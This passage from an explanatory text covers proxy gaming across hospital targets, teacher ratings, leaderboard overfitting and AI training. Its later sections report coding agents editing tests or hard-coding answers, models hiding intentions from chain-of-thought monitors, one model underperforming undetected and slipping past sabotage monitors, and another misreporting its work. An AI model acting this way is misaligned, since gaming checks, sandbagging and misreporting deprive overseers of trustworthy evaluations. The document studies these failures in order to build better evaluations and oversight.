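The multitask problem can arise without any false records. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

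Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. Patient surveys provide a rough check. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients reported waits that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Waits had probably improved, though by much less than the official figures suggested. Bevan later argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the targets did improve care.

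The star ratings were a poor guide to quality in areas the targets did not cover. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study that found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. An individual service could be dangerously bad in a three-star trust or excellent in a trust with no stars.

### Choosing the weights

The best weights for a composite depend on what the designer wants it to predict. Researchers on the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Gates Foundation, studied this with about 3,000 volunteer teachers in the United States. They measured each teacher by pupils' gains on state tests, gains on harder tests with open-ended questions, pupil surveys, and observers' scores for videos of lessons. To calculate a gain, they predicted each pupil's score from the previous year's score and the pupil's background, then averaged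 the differences between actual and predicted scores across the class.

A teacher could still look good because she had been given promising pupils. To check for this, the MET project combined teachers' measures from one school year, then randomly assigned class lists among teachers of the same subject and grade in the same school for the next (*Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching*, 2013). Pupils of teachers with higher composite scores learned more, and on average the difference was about as large as predicted. The predictions were still wrong for many individual teachers, and the experiment could not test comparisons between schools.

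Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, calculated the weights that would best predict each of several targets. Most of the weight usually went to the measure that matched the target. For example, past gains on state tests were the best predictor of future gains on state tests. The measures had something in common, which roughly equal weights captured, but they also differed in lasting ways. A school therefore has to decide which outcome it values before it can use statistics to choose the weights.

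The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project favoured giving state test gains between 33% and 50% of the weight in a composite rating of teachers. Composites in this range predicted state test gains nearly as well as one that relied heavily on those tests, and they predicted gains on harder tests somewhat better. Combining the measures also produced steadier ratings from year to year than using test gains alone.

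These results come from study volunteers, who probably had little reason to game the measures. Once pay depends on a composite, the reward for an hour spent on one measure is that measure's weight times the increase the hour produces. If an hour of test practice raises the test component by 2 points and an hour of lesson planning raises the observation component by 1, test practice earns twice the reward under equal weights. The best weights for predicting good teaching may therefore differ from the best weights for encouraging it.

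### Whether a good score can offset a bad one

Mihaly and colleagues call a weighted average a *compensatory* rule, because a high score on one measure can offset a low one on another. A *conjunctive* rule requires a passing score on every measure, much like taking the minimum score from several reward models. A *disjunctive* rule requires only one passing score, as when students can pass a school-leaving exam on any of several attempts.

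A conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every measure, prevents a hospital from offsetting a dangerous service with short waiting times, but it also fails good hospitals by chance. A hospital with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten only 60% of the time. A disjunctive rule, which requires only one pass, can let weak candidates through by chance. A student with a 20% chance of passing each of five independent attempts has a 67% chance of passing at least once.

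The current English system for rating NHS trusts is mostly compensatory. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, each trust receives a score from 1 (best) to 4 on every metric that applies to it. The unweighted average of these scores places the trust in one of four segments, also numbered from 1 (best) to 4. The boundary between segments 2 and 3 is 2.34, the mean for all organisations in 2025/26. The other two boundaries are about one standard deviation either side of that mean, so a trust is in segment 1 if its average is below 1.94 and in segment 4 if its average is above 2.77.

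Finance is the exception, because a trust in deficit can be placed no higher than segment 3, however good its other results. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, calls this override too blunt.

If a trust with 20 metrics worsens from 2 to 4 on one of them, its average score rises by 0.10, and it can offset this by improving by one point on each of two others. Some of those points may take little effort to gain. On a metric with an 80% standard, every trust that reaches 80% scores 1, and the best trust below it scores 2. A trust at 79.9% can gain at least a full point from a tiny improvement, but a trust at 80% gains nothing by improving further. Bevan and Hood found the same incentive in the star ratings, where ambulance trusts tried to meet the 75% target but not exceed it.

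Trusts also have an incentive to withhold data, because the average leaves out any metric for which a trust submits none. If the trust with 20 metrics has an average of 2.40 and scores 4 on one of them, leaving that one out lowers its average to 2.32 and moves it from segment 3 to segment 2. NHS England flags missing data for investigation, so a trust that tried this could be caught.

Cut-offs also make small differences more visible. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* update for the second quarter of 2025/26 reports that 38 trusts changed segment, six as a direct result of the financial override. According to HSJ's *38 trusts move league table segment*, very few of the 38 trusts' scores changed significantly. At the time, the segments were quartiles, so a trust could also move because others had improved or declined. The fixed cut-offs for 2026/27 reduce but do not remove this effect,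 because some metrics still score a trust by its rank among the others. NHS England advises against treating a change of segment as a sign of improvement or decline.

### When another measure adds little

Adding indicators would not have stopped trusts from altering their records if the same staff had supplied the new data. The indicators would have shared a weakness, as reward models do when they are trained on the same human comparisons. The patient survey was more useful because hospital staff did not fill it in.

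The MET project found a similar effect in classroom observation. Scores differed more between observers than between lessons, so having a second person observe a teacher improved reliability much more than having the first person observe another lesson with the same habits of judgement. School administrators rated their own teachers somewhat higher than outsiders did but ranked them similarly, and the project suggested using outside observers for some teachers as a check.

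A new measure can also cause harm. Adding death rates to cover the clinical quality that the star ratings missed, for example, could discourage surgeons from operating on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates has this effect. Only about 2% of patients die in the kind of surgery they discuss, so if a surgeon does 100 such operations a year, one extra death raises her rate from 2% to 3%.

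The current ratings have a similar gap. Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) criticizes them for leaving out many clinical outcomes. Nine months later, Patient Safety Learning reported that the think tank's chief executive, Thea Stein, had warned that the league tables had created "exactly the conditions in which gaming behaviour tends to emerge". Her warning is about incentives and does not establish that trusts have gamed the new ratings.

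NHS England publishes some measures without scoring them. For example, a trust may report more safety problems because its staff are more open about mistakes, so scoring those reports could penalize honesty. Leaving a measure unscored removes the incentive to hide problems, but by Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument it also gives managers less reason to work on those problems than on the measures that count toward the rating.

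## Hidden test sets and how repeated use wears them out

When a designer adds measures or scores them cautiously, the optimizer can still optimize against every measure that counts toward the score. The designer can instead hide part of the measurement. In machine learning, the hidden part is usually a *test set*, a collection of questions with known answers that developers keep out of training.

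Hiding the test set keeps memorization from inflating the score. A large model can score perfectly on its training photographs by memorizing their labels, without learning to recognize anything. Memorized labels don't help on new photographs, so the hidden test score estimates how well the model would do on others from the same source. The estimate still has some random error. With 10,000 test photographs, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time.

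Hiding a test set doesn't fix flaws in the measure. If graders prefer long answers, they will prefer them on hidden questions too. The hidden score is also only an unbiased estimate if nobody used it to choose the model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that, strictly speaking, a test set stops being one as soon as the developer has learned something from it. Developers nonetheless test a version, adjust it based on the score and test again, which is called *adaptive reuse*.

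### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits many sets of random guesses on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set will get about half the answers right, but the best will score a little above 50% by luck.

She can do much better by using the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe the following attack:

1. Submit k sets of random guesses and note their scores.
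2. Keep the sets that scored above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The table shows the expected scores on the 10,000 questions. On new questions, the participant would score 50% in every case.

| Sets of guesses (k) | Score of the best set | Score of the majority vote |
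|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

In general, if a participant fixes k attempts in advance, the error in the scores on n questions is of order √(log k / n). If later attempts use earlier scores, the worst-case error is of order √(k/n). For n = 10,000 and k = 100, these formulas give about 0.02 and 0.10. They leave out constants, so they don't match the actual gains in the first row, which are 1.3 and 2.2 points. The difference in growth matters more, because going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the first error by 1.4 and the second by 10.

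Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores, so one round of feedback is enough. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the host rounds every score to the nearest 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Developers who try many settings and keep whatever raises the score are doing a milder version of the same thing, though they don't submit random guesses.

### Two ways of revealing less

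Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a *reusable holdout*, a hidden set that answers questions through a filter. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows when a participant wants to know a model's accuracy:

1. The host computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, the host returns the training accuracy.
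3. If they differ by more, the host returns the hidden accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the host stops answering.

If a model gets 80% on the training set and 78% on the hidden set, the participant receives the answer "80%" and learns only that the two scores are close. If the model gets 80% and 65%, the participant receives a number near 65%, which uses one unit of the budget. The noise ensures that no single hidden question has much effect on the answers, a property called *differential privacy*. Dwork and colleagues use this property to prove that the number of answers can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

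In one experiment, the training set and the hidden set each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. On an ordinary hidden set, the model's accuracy appeared to be over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy was close to 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 features did carry information, the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

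The formal guarantee needs many more hidden examples than this experiment suggests, because the experiment used settings below those the proof requires. By the theorem's formula, answering 1,000 queries to within 5 points, with ten corrections and 95% confidence, takes about 70 million hidden examples. The method also compares the hidden score with a training accuracy, which a language model trained on general text doesn't have. But the theorem allows any other estimate in its place, so a developer could submit a forecast of the model's score, and the host would reveal a number only if the forecast was badly wrong.

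The *Ladder*, the algorithm that Blum and Hardt propose, is simpler because it is designed only for competitions. A competition's public ranking, or *leaderboard*, needs only each participant's best result. The host follows these steps:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden set.
2. If it beats the participant's best published score by more than a fixed margin, such as 1 point, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
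3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

The majority-vote attack depends on knowing which random guesses did slightly better than half, and the Ladder hides this for almost all the guesses. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. Relatively few sequences of published scores are therefore possible, and they reveal little about the answers.

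Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the Ladder's best published score is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3). For n = 10,000 and k = 100, this is about 0.08, hardly better than the worst case of 0.10 for exact scores. For k = 10,000, it is about 0.10, while the worst case for exact scores is 1, so an exact score may be worthless. The Ladder achieves this by not giving most submissions their own score. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method could give accurate scores to many more than n² submissions if each can depend on earlier scores.

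One version of the Ladder needs no tuning because it sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt tested this version on 4,000 hidden labels with an attack adapted to exploit it. The reported score stayed within the range that chance would produce, while exact scores became badly inflated. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a competition on predicting photo quality. Within the top ten, only a few entries between fifth and eighth place changed order. The Ladder therefore did little harm to that competition, but there had been little overfitting for it to prevent.

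A participant with several accounts can collect more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the host needs about ten times as many if someone has ten accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each participant, so the host doesn't have to know who owns which account.

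### How much wear researchers found

The photo competition ran on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Kaggle divides each hidden test set into a public and a private part without telling participants which questions are in which. Participants see their public scores throughout the contest. Kaggle reveals the private scores, which determine the winner, only at the end. If both parts are random samples, any systematic gap between them measures how far participants have adapted to the public part.

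*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 scored on plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within 2 points and as likely to be negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but one of them had not split its data randomly and the others had very small test sets. One public set had only 90 examples, and another competition's data came from seven people.

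Overfitting should be worst among the best submissions, because they have probably adapted most to the public score. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% in the four most popular accuracy competitions, one of which had 35,247 submissions. Two competitions showed little sign of a gap between public and private scores. The other two had gaps of about 1 point, and the public score overstated the private one in only one of them. Statistical tests showed more deviation than chance would explain, so repeated use had probably worn the test sets somewhat, but too little to change which submissions were best. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says these results deeply surprised its authors.

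Results are more mixed for hyperparameter searches, in which a program tries many training settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to that score in about 60% of searches and some in the rest.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied wear over a longer period. Researchers had compared their models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

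The pattern of these drops across models doesn't fit severe wear. Newer models had more chance to adapt to the old test, so wear should have reduced their accuracy more, but they lost less. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also kept almost the same order. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, concludes that continuing to improve on the old test was seemingly the best way to do well on the new one.

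Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers whether each photograph showed its supposed subject. When they built a test from the photographs that workers had accepted most often, the models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the original acceptance rate instead, the models scored 12 points lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in this matching. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points lost were unexplained. Some of that could be wear, since Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out wear that lowers every model's score by roughly the same amount.

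### Why the worst case did not happen

One reason is that the models were similar. Correlated errors, which make an ensemble less useful, make a test set last longer because a near-copy of an earlier model has little new chance of scoring well by luck. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Luck can affect the difference between two models' scores only on photographs that one gets right and the other gets wrong, so for two equally accurate models tested on 10,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.6.

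Mania and colleagues calculate that a test with 50,000 photographs can score about 257,000 models to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, if researchers choose all the models in advance and each is about 76% accurate. Accounting for how similar the models are raises that number about fourfold. By contrast, the majority-vote attack on 50,000 yes-or-no questions would inflate a score by 1 point after about 100 sets of guesses.

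Researchers also make limited use of test scores. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that people submit only models that training could plausibly produce, and these models' predictions are a tiny fraction of all possible sets of answers. ImageNet is also harder to attack than a yes-or-no test because a random guess among its 1,000 categories is right only one time in a thousand and so reveals much less about the answers.

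Roelofs and colleagues take their results as a reason to doubt that limiting test reuse makes machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle already limits how often participants can submit. Kaggle participants also have an unusually good incentive not to inflate their public scores, because the private score decides who wins. Inflating the public score gains them nothing and may lead them to choose a worse final entry.

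### Language models and public leaderboards

Chatbot developers often aim for a high public ranking because it attracts customers and press coverage. Chatbot Arena became the best-known of these rankings. A visitor to the website types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Because visitors keep asking new questions, the test should be hard to overfit.

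*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site, as the paper discloses.

To measure how much this practice can raise scores, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part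 of that difference may be real, since picking the best version may well lead a company to release a better model. The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures conflict. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another it reports about 50 points from testing 20.

Private testing also gives developers more of the questions. When a company runs its own model, the site has to send each question to the company's servers, so the company can keep it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Old questions are useful because visitors repeat some of them, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

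Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on such data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the site. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred each copy's answers to those of a small Llama model on 500 difficult questions from the site. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

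| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on the site's questions | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge didn't improve. Singh and colleagues read this as overfitting to the site. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can get better at conversation without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test. Many of the site's visitors are software developers, and some of the gain may be a real improvement at answering the kinds of questions visitors ask.

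Fixed tests have a more direct problem, called *contamination*, when the training data contain the test questions. Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which can easily include published questions. A model that would otherwise score 50% will score about 60% if it has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions. The Ladder and Thresholdout cannot prevent this, because they only limit what a developer learns from scores, and the developer already has the questions. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires sending the questions there, so even a secret test is no longer fully secret after its first use.

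### A budget for a hidden test

The host of a hidden test has to decide who sees the questions, who sees the scores, and how often and how precisely to report them. One workable arrangement extends Kaggle's division into three sets.

| Set | Who sees the questions | Who sees the scores | How often | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Everyone | Everyone | No limit | Exactly |
| Feedback | The host, and developers who run their own models | The developer, and the public when a score improves | A fixed number of attempts per organisation | Only improvements larger than one standard error |
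| Final | The host alone, if possible | Everyone, after the contest or release | Once per model | Exactly, with a margin of error |

A host should set the number of attempts on the feedback set according to how much participants gain from a high score there. On 10,000 yes-or-no questions with exact scores, a determined attacker would need about 20 sets of guesses to gain 1 point and about 500 to gain 5. If only the final score brings a reward, thousands of attempts probably do little harm, as on Kaggle. If companies advertise the feedback score, the host should assume something closer to the attack. Singh and colleagues propose allowing each company at most three private versions at a time and banning the withdrawal of scores. Publishing every score also lets readers see how many attempts the best one was chosen from.

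A test set's size matters as much as its secrecy. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 questions as a reasonable minimum. Hard tests for language models may be much smaller, because experts have to write each question. With 300 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the best of 27 equally accurate models would score nearly 6 points too high on average. A host who can't add more questions should allow fewer attempts and treat small differences between models as ties.

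*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to a validation set after each round. For the sets in the table, this means last year's final set becomes this year's feedback set, and the old feedback set can become practice material. The host then needs only one new set a year, but has to write it in the same way as the others, which is hard. In the ImageNet replication, a slight change in how workers chose the photographs moved scores by more than ten points.

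## Keeping some measures out of training

Developers mostly use hidden test sets to evaluate finished models, but they also want to know during training whether the policy is still improving. They can build the reward from some of their measures and only monitor the others. Measures used neither to train the policy nor to select it are called *held-out measures*. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out measures stall or fall, the policy is probably gaming the reward.

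### Splitting the human comparisons

Bai and colleagues (2022) ran an early check of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the two reward models discussed under ensembles, which were trained on separate halves of the preference data. They did this because asking people about each policy's new answers takes too long and costs too much.

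The two reward models' scores diverged less when the models were larger. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become less reliable at higher scores, and that larger ones are more robust.

The gap between two models' scores shows only part of the error. Suppose each model's score is the true value, plus an error that both models share, plus an error of its own. Optimizing against one model can raise all three parts of its score, but the other model's score rises only with the true value and the shared error. If the first score rises by 5 points and the second by 3, the 2-point difference comes from the first model's own error. The other 3 points could be real improvement, shared error or both.

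Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their test is inconclusive for this reason. The padded summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found, for example, would probably have scored well with both models. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of overoptimization, but a small gap is only weak evidence against it.

The check also leaves each model with only half the comparisons to learn from. By the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues, this reduces the useful optimization budget by about 0.7 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. That loss is probably acceptable for a developer with 100,000 comparisons, but one with 3,000 would be left with two reward models hardly better than chance.

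### Visible and hidden tests in coding

In programming, the held-out measure can be a set of tests. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code, receives a *specification* of what the program should do and some visible tests that it can work towards. Evaluators then run hidden tests on the result. A program that meets the specification passes both sets, while one that only stores the expected answers to the visible tests fails the hidden ones.

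*SpecBench* (2026) applies this design to long coding projects. The visible tests check separate features, and the hidden tests check whether the program works in realistic use. For a spreadsheet program, one visible test might sort a column and another might add up some cells, while a hidden test might sort a column of sums. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. Models with higher MMLU scores, a rough measure of general ability, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest model had a gap.

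This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports that more capable models were better at exploiting flaws in their tasks, but both can be true. A weak model may fail the hidden tests without trying to cheat, because it can't make the features work together. A strong model can build the whole program, so it needs shortcuts less, and the hidden tests may not catch the ones it does take.

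*EvilGenie* (2025) examined how well hidden tests identify cheating. It gave agents programming problems from LiveCodeBench in an environment where they could easily store the answers or edit the test files. It sorted the solutions by whether they passed all tests, passed the visible tests but failed some hidden ones, or failed visible tests. Reviewers then read every solution that an automated check or a language-model judge had flagged.

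Cheats should be in the middle group, which passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one, but some were not. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the general problem, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. In three others, it stored the answers to only a few visible tests and failed the rest. An honest program with a bug can also be in the middle group. Hidden tests caught few cheats that the language-model judge had missed. The count of cheats may be too low, because the reviewers assumed that unflagged solutions were honest.

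Adding hidden tests helps catch a shortcut only if the tests can include inputs on which it fails. A shortcut that works on 90% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing ten randomly chosen hidden tests, and almost no chance of passing a hundred.

### Watching, deciding and training

A developer can use a held-out measure in three ways, and each gives the policy more information about it than the one before:

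- She can *watch* it, recording the score without acting on it.
- She can use it to *decide* when to stop training or which of several runs to keep.
- She can *train* on it, so that its score of each answer changes the policy.

One can count this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a developer trains 16 policies and keeps the one with the best hidden score, four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify her choice, since 2⁴ = 16. The hidden measure affects the final policy only through that choice, so it conveys at most 4 bits.

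| Use | Example | Upper limit on the information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Nobody acts on the score | 0 bits |
| Deciding | Keep one of 16 runs | 4 bits |
| Deciding | Keep one of 16 runs, stopped at one of 100 points | 10.6 bits |
| Deciding repeatedly | Keep one of 16 runs in each of ten rounds | 40 bits |
| Training | Grade 100,000 answers as pass or fail | 100,000 bits |

Using a hidden measure to pick the best of 16 runs applies only four bits of selection, which can do little harm if flaws that fool the measure are rare. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing such a flaw. The chance that any of the 16 has it is then at most 1.6%, so the developer will almost certainly not pick a flawed run. If the chance is 1 in 4, at least one run will have the flaw 99% of the time, and the developer may well pick it because the flaw raises its score. Selection can only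 choose among flaws that the runs already have, whereas training on the measure can create new ones by rewarding each small step towards an answer that the measure overrates. Once the developer trains on the hidden measure, it becomes an ordinary proxy, and she needs another measure to check it.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with a man called Bob who is looking for a French speaker. If Bob asks strangers to translate a phrase, the first who can do it probably speaks French. If he instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to anyone who can say a particular sentence in French, the first person to see it will look up the translation and claim the money, so a correct answer no longer gives Bob any evidence that the person speaks French.

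The same reasoning applies to a test of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. Suppose that one training method in ten produces an aligned model, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others pass the test. If the developer tries methods until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, and she needs five or six attempts on average. If she instead trains a model on the test until it passes, the chance could stay near 10%, because a misaligned model can learn to pass too.

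MacDermott acknowledges that selecting models with a poor test achieves little. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to strictly separating measures for training from measures for checking. It points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, and argues that some proxies are more useful in training while others are more useful held in reserve. The measures left out of training determine how well a developer can still assess alignment and how much it costs to retrain. This is compatible with MacDermott's argument as long as some good measure stays in reserve.

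### Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers use a second model, called a *monitor*, to look for signs of misbehaviour in this *chain of thought*. The signs can be plain, as when some models wrote "Let's hack" before they subverted a task. The reasoning is therefore a valuable held-out measure, as long as training does not reward models for how it looks.

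OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing suspicious reasoning did not eliminate misbehaviour and could lead models to hide their intentions. It advised developers not to apply strong optimization pressure to models' reasoning. Since unfiltered reasoning may be unsuitable for users, it suggested showing them a version summarized or cleaned up by a separate model.

OpenAI made this part of a wider proposal in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's aspiration is for these to be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines include a rule that automated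 graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

The rule is easy to break by accident. In some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the graders saw the models' reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, which CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces, describes the exposure as limited. OpenAI corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

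Developers are trying to preserve what they call *monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

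OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

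These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its usual behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the flagging system relied on the written reasoning, some of that drop could reflect the fall in monitorability.

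Hiding the reasoning from graders may also not be enough to preserve it. Graders still score the answer, which the reasoning shapes, so training changes the reasoning indirectly. More capable models may also have better control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

### What to do with a failure that training never sees

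If a developer catches a model cheating but does not train against the behavior she saw, she still has a model that cheats. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), where reviewers grade AI companies on safety, some raise this objection to the industry's reliance on monitoring reasoning and on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention".

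One option is to fix the problem a monitor finds and leave the monitor's verdict out of the reward. If a monitor finds agents passing a task by editing its tests, the developer can lock the test files, remove the task, or have the grader penalize the edit. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning up training data and adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit the environment. The grader then scores the model's actions without reading its reasoning.

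OpenAI followed a similar course with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole task histories before it restored limited access. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the company also says that monitoring reasoning has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither shows how much of the improvement would remain when measured by a monitor that had not been used in the repairs.

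A detector kept out of training can still influence the model through repairs. If a developer tries one change after another until the detector stops raising alarms, she may end up with a change that removes only the signs it picks up. She can check for this with a second detector that works differently and plays no part in the repairs. If alarms from the first fall by 90% and those from the second by only 30%, much of the apparent improvement is probably limited to what the first can detect. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that researchers can study remedies by iterating, or even training, against detectors, and that this is more useful the more robust the detector is. It also helps if the failure is repeatable, since a developer cannot tell whether she has fixed something that happened only once.

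A developer can also refuse to use the model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it carried out tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model. In MacDermott's terms, this means drawing new candidates, but they won't be independent of the old one. If the fault lies in the base model, they could all inherit it.

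Refusal also depends on whether the developer is willing to accept the consequences. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

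## Secret rules in public institutions: bank stress tests and audit selection

A developer can learn from a measure without using it in training, but a regulator's measures often need to have consequences for the firms it supervises. The regulator can instead keep the formula secret. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, did this for more than a decade with the models behind its *stress tests*, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. It published the models in 2025.

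### How a stress test sets a bank's capital

A bank's *capital* is roughly what its owners would have left after selling all its assets and paying its debts. Losses reduce it first, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse recession. Regulators set each bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more.

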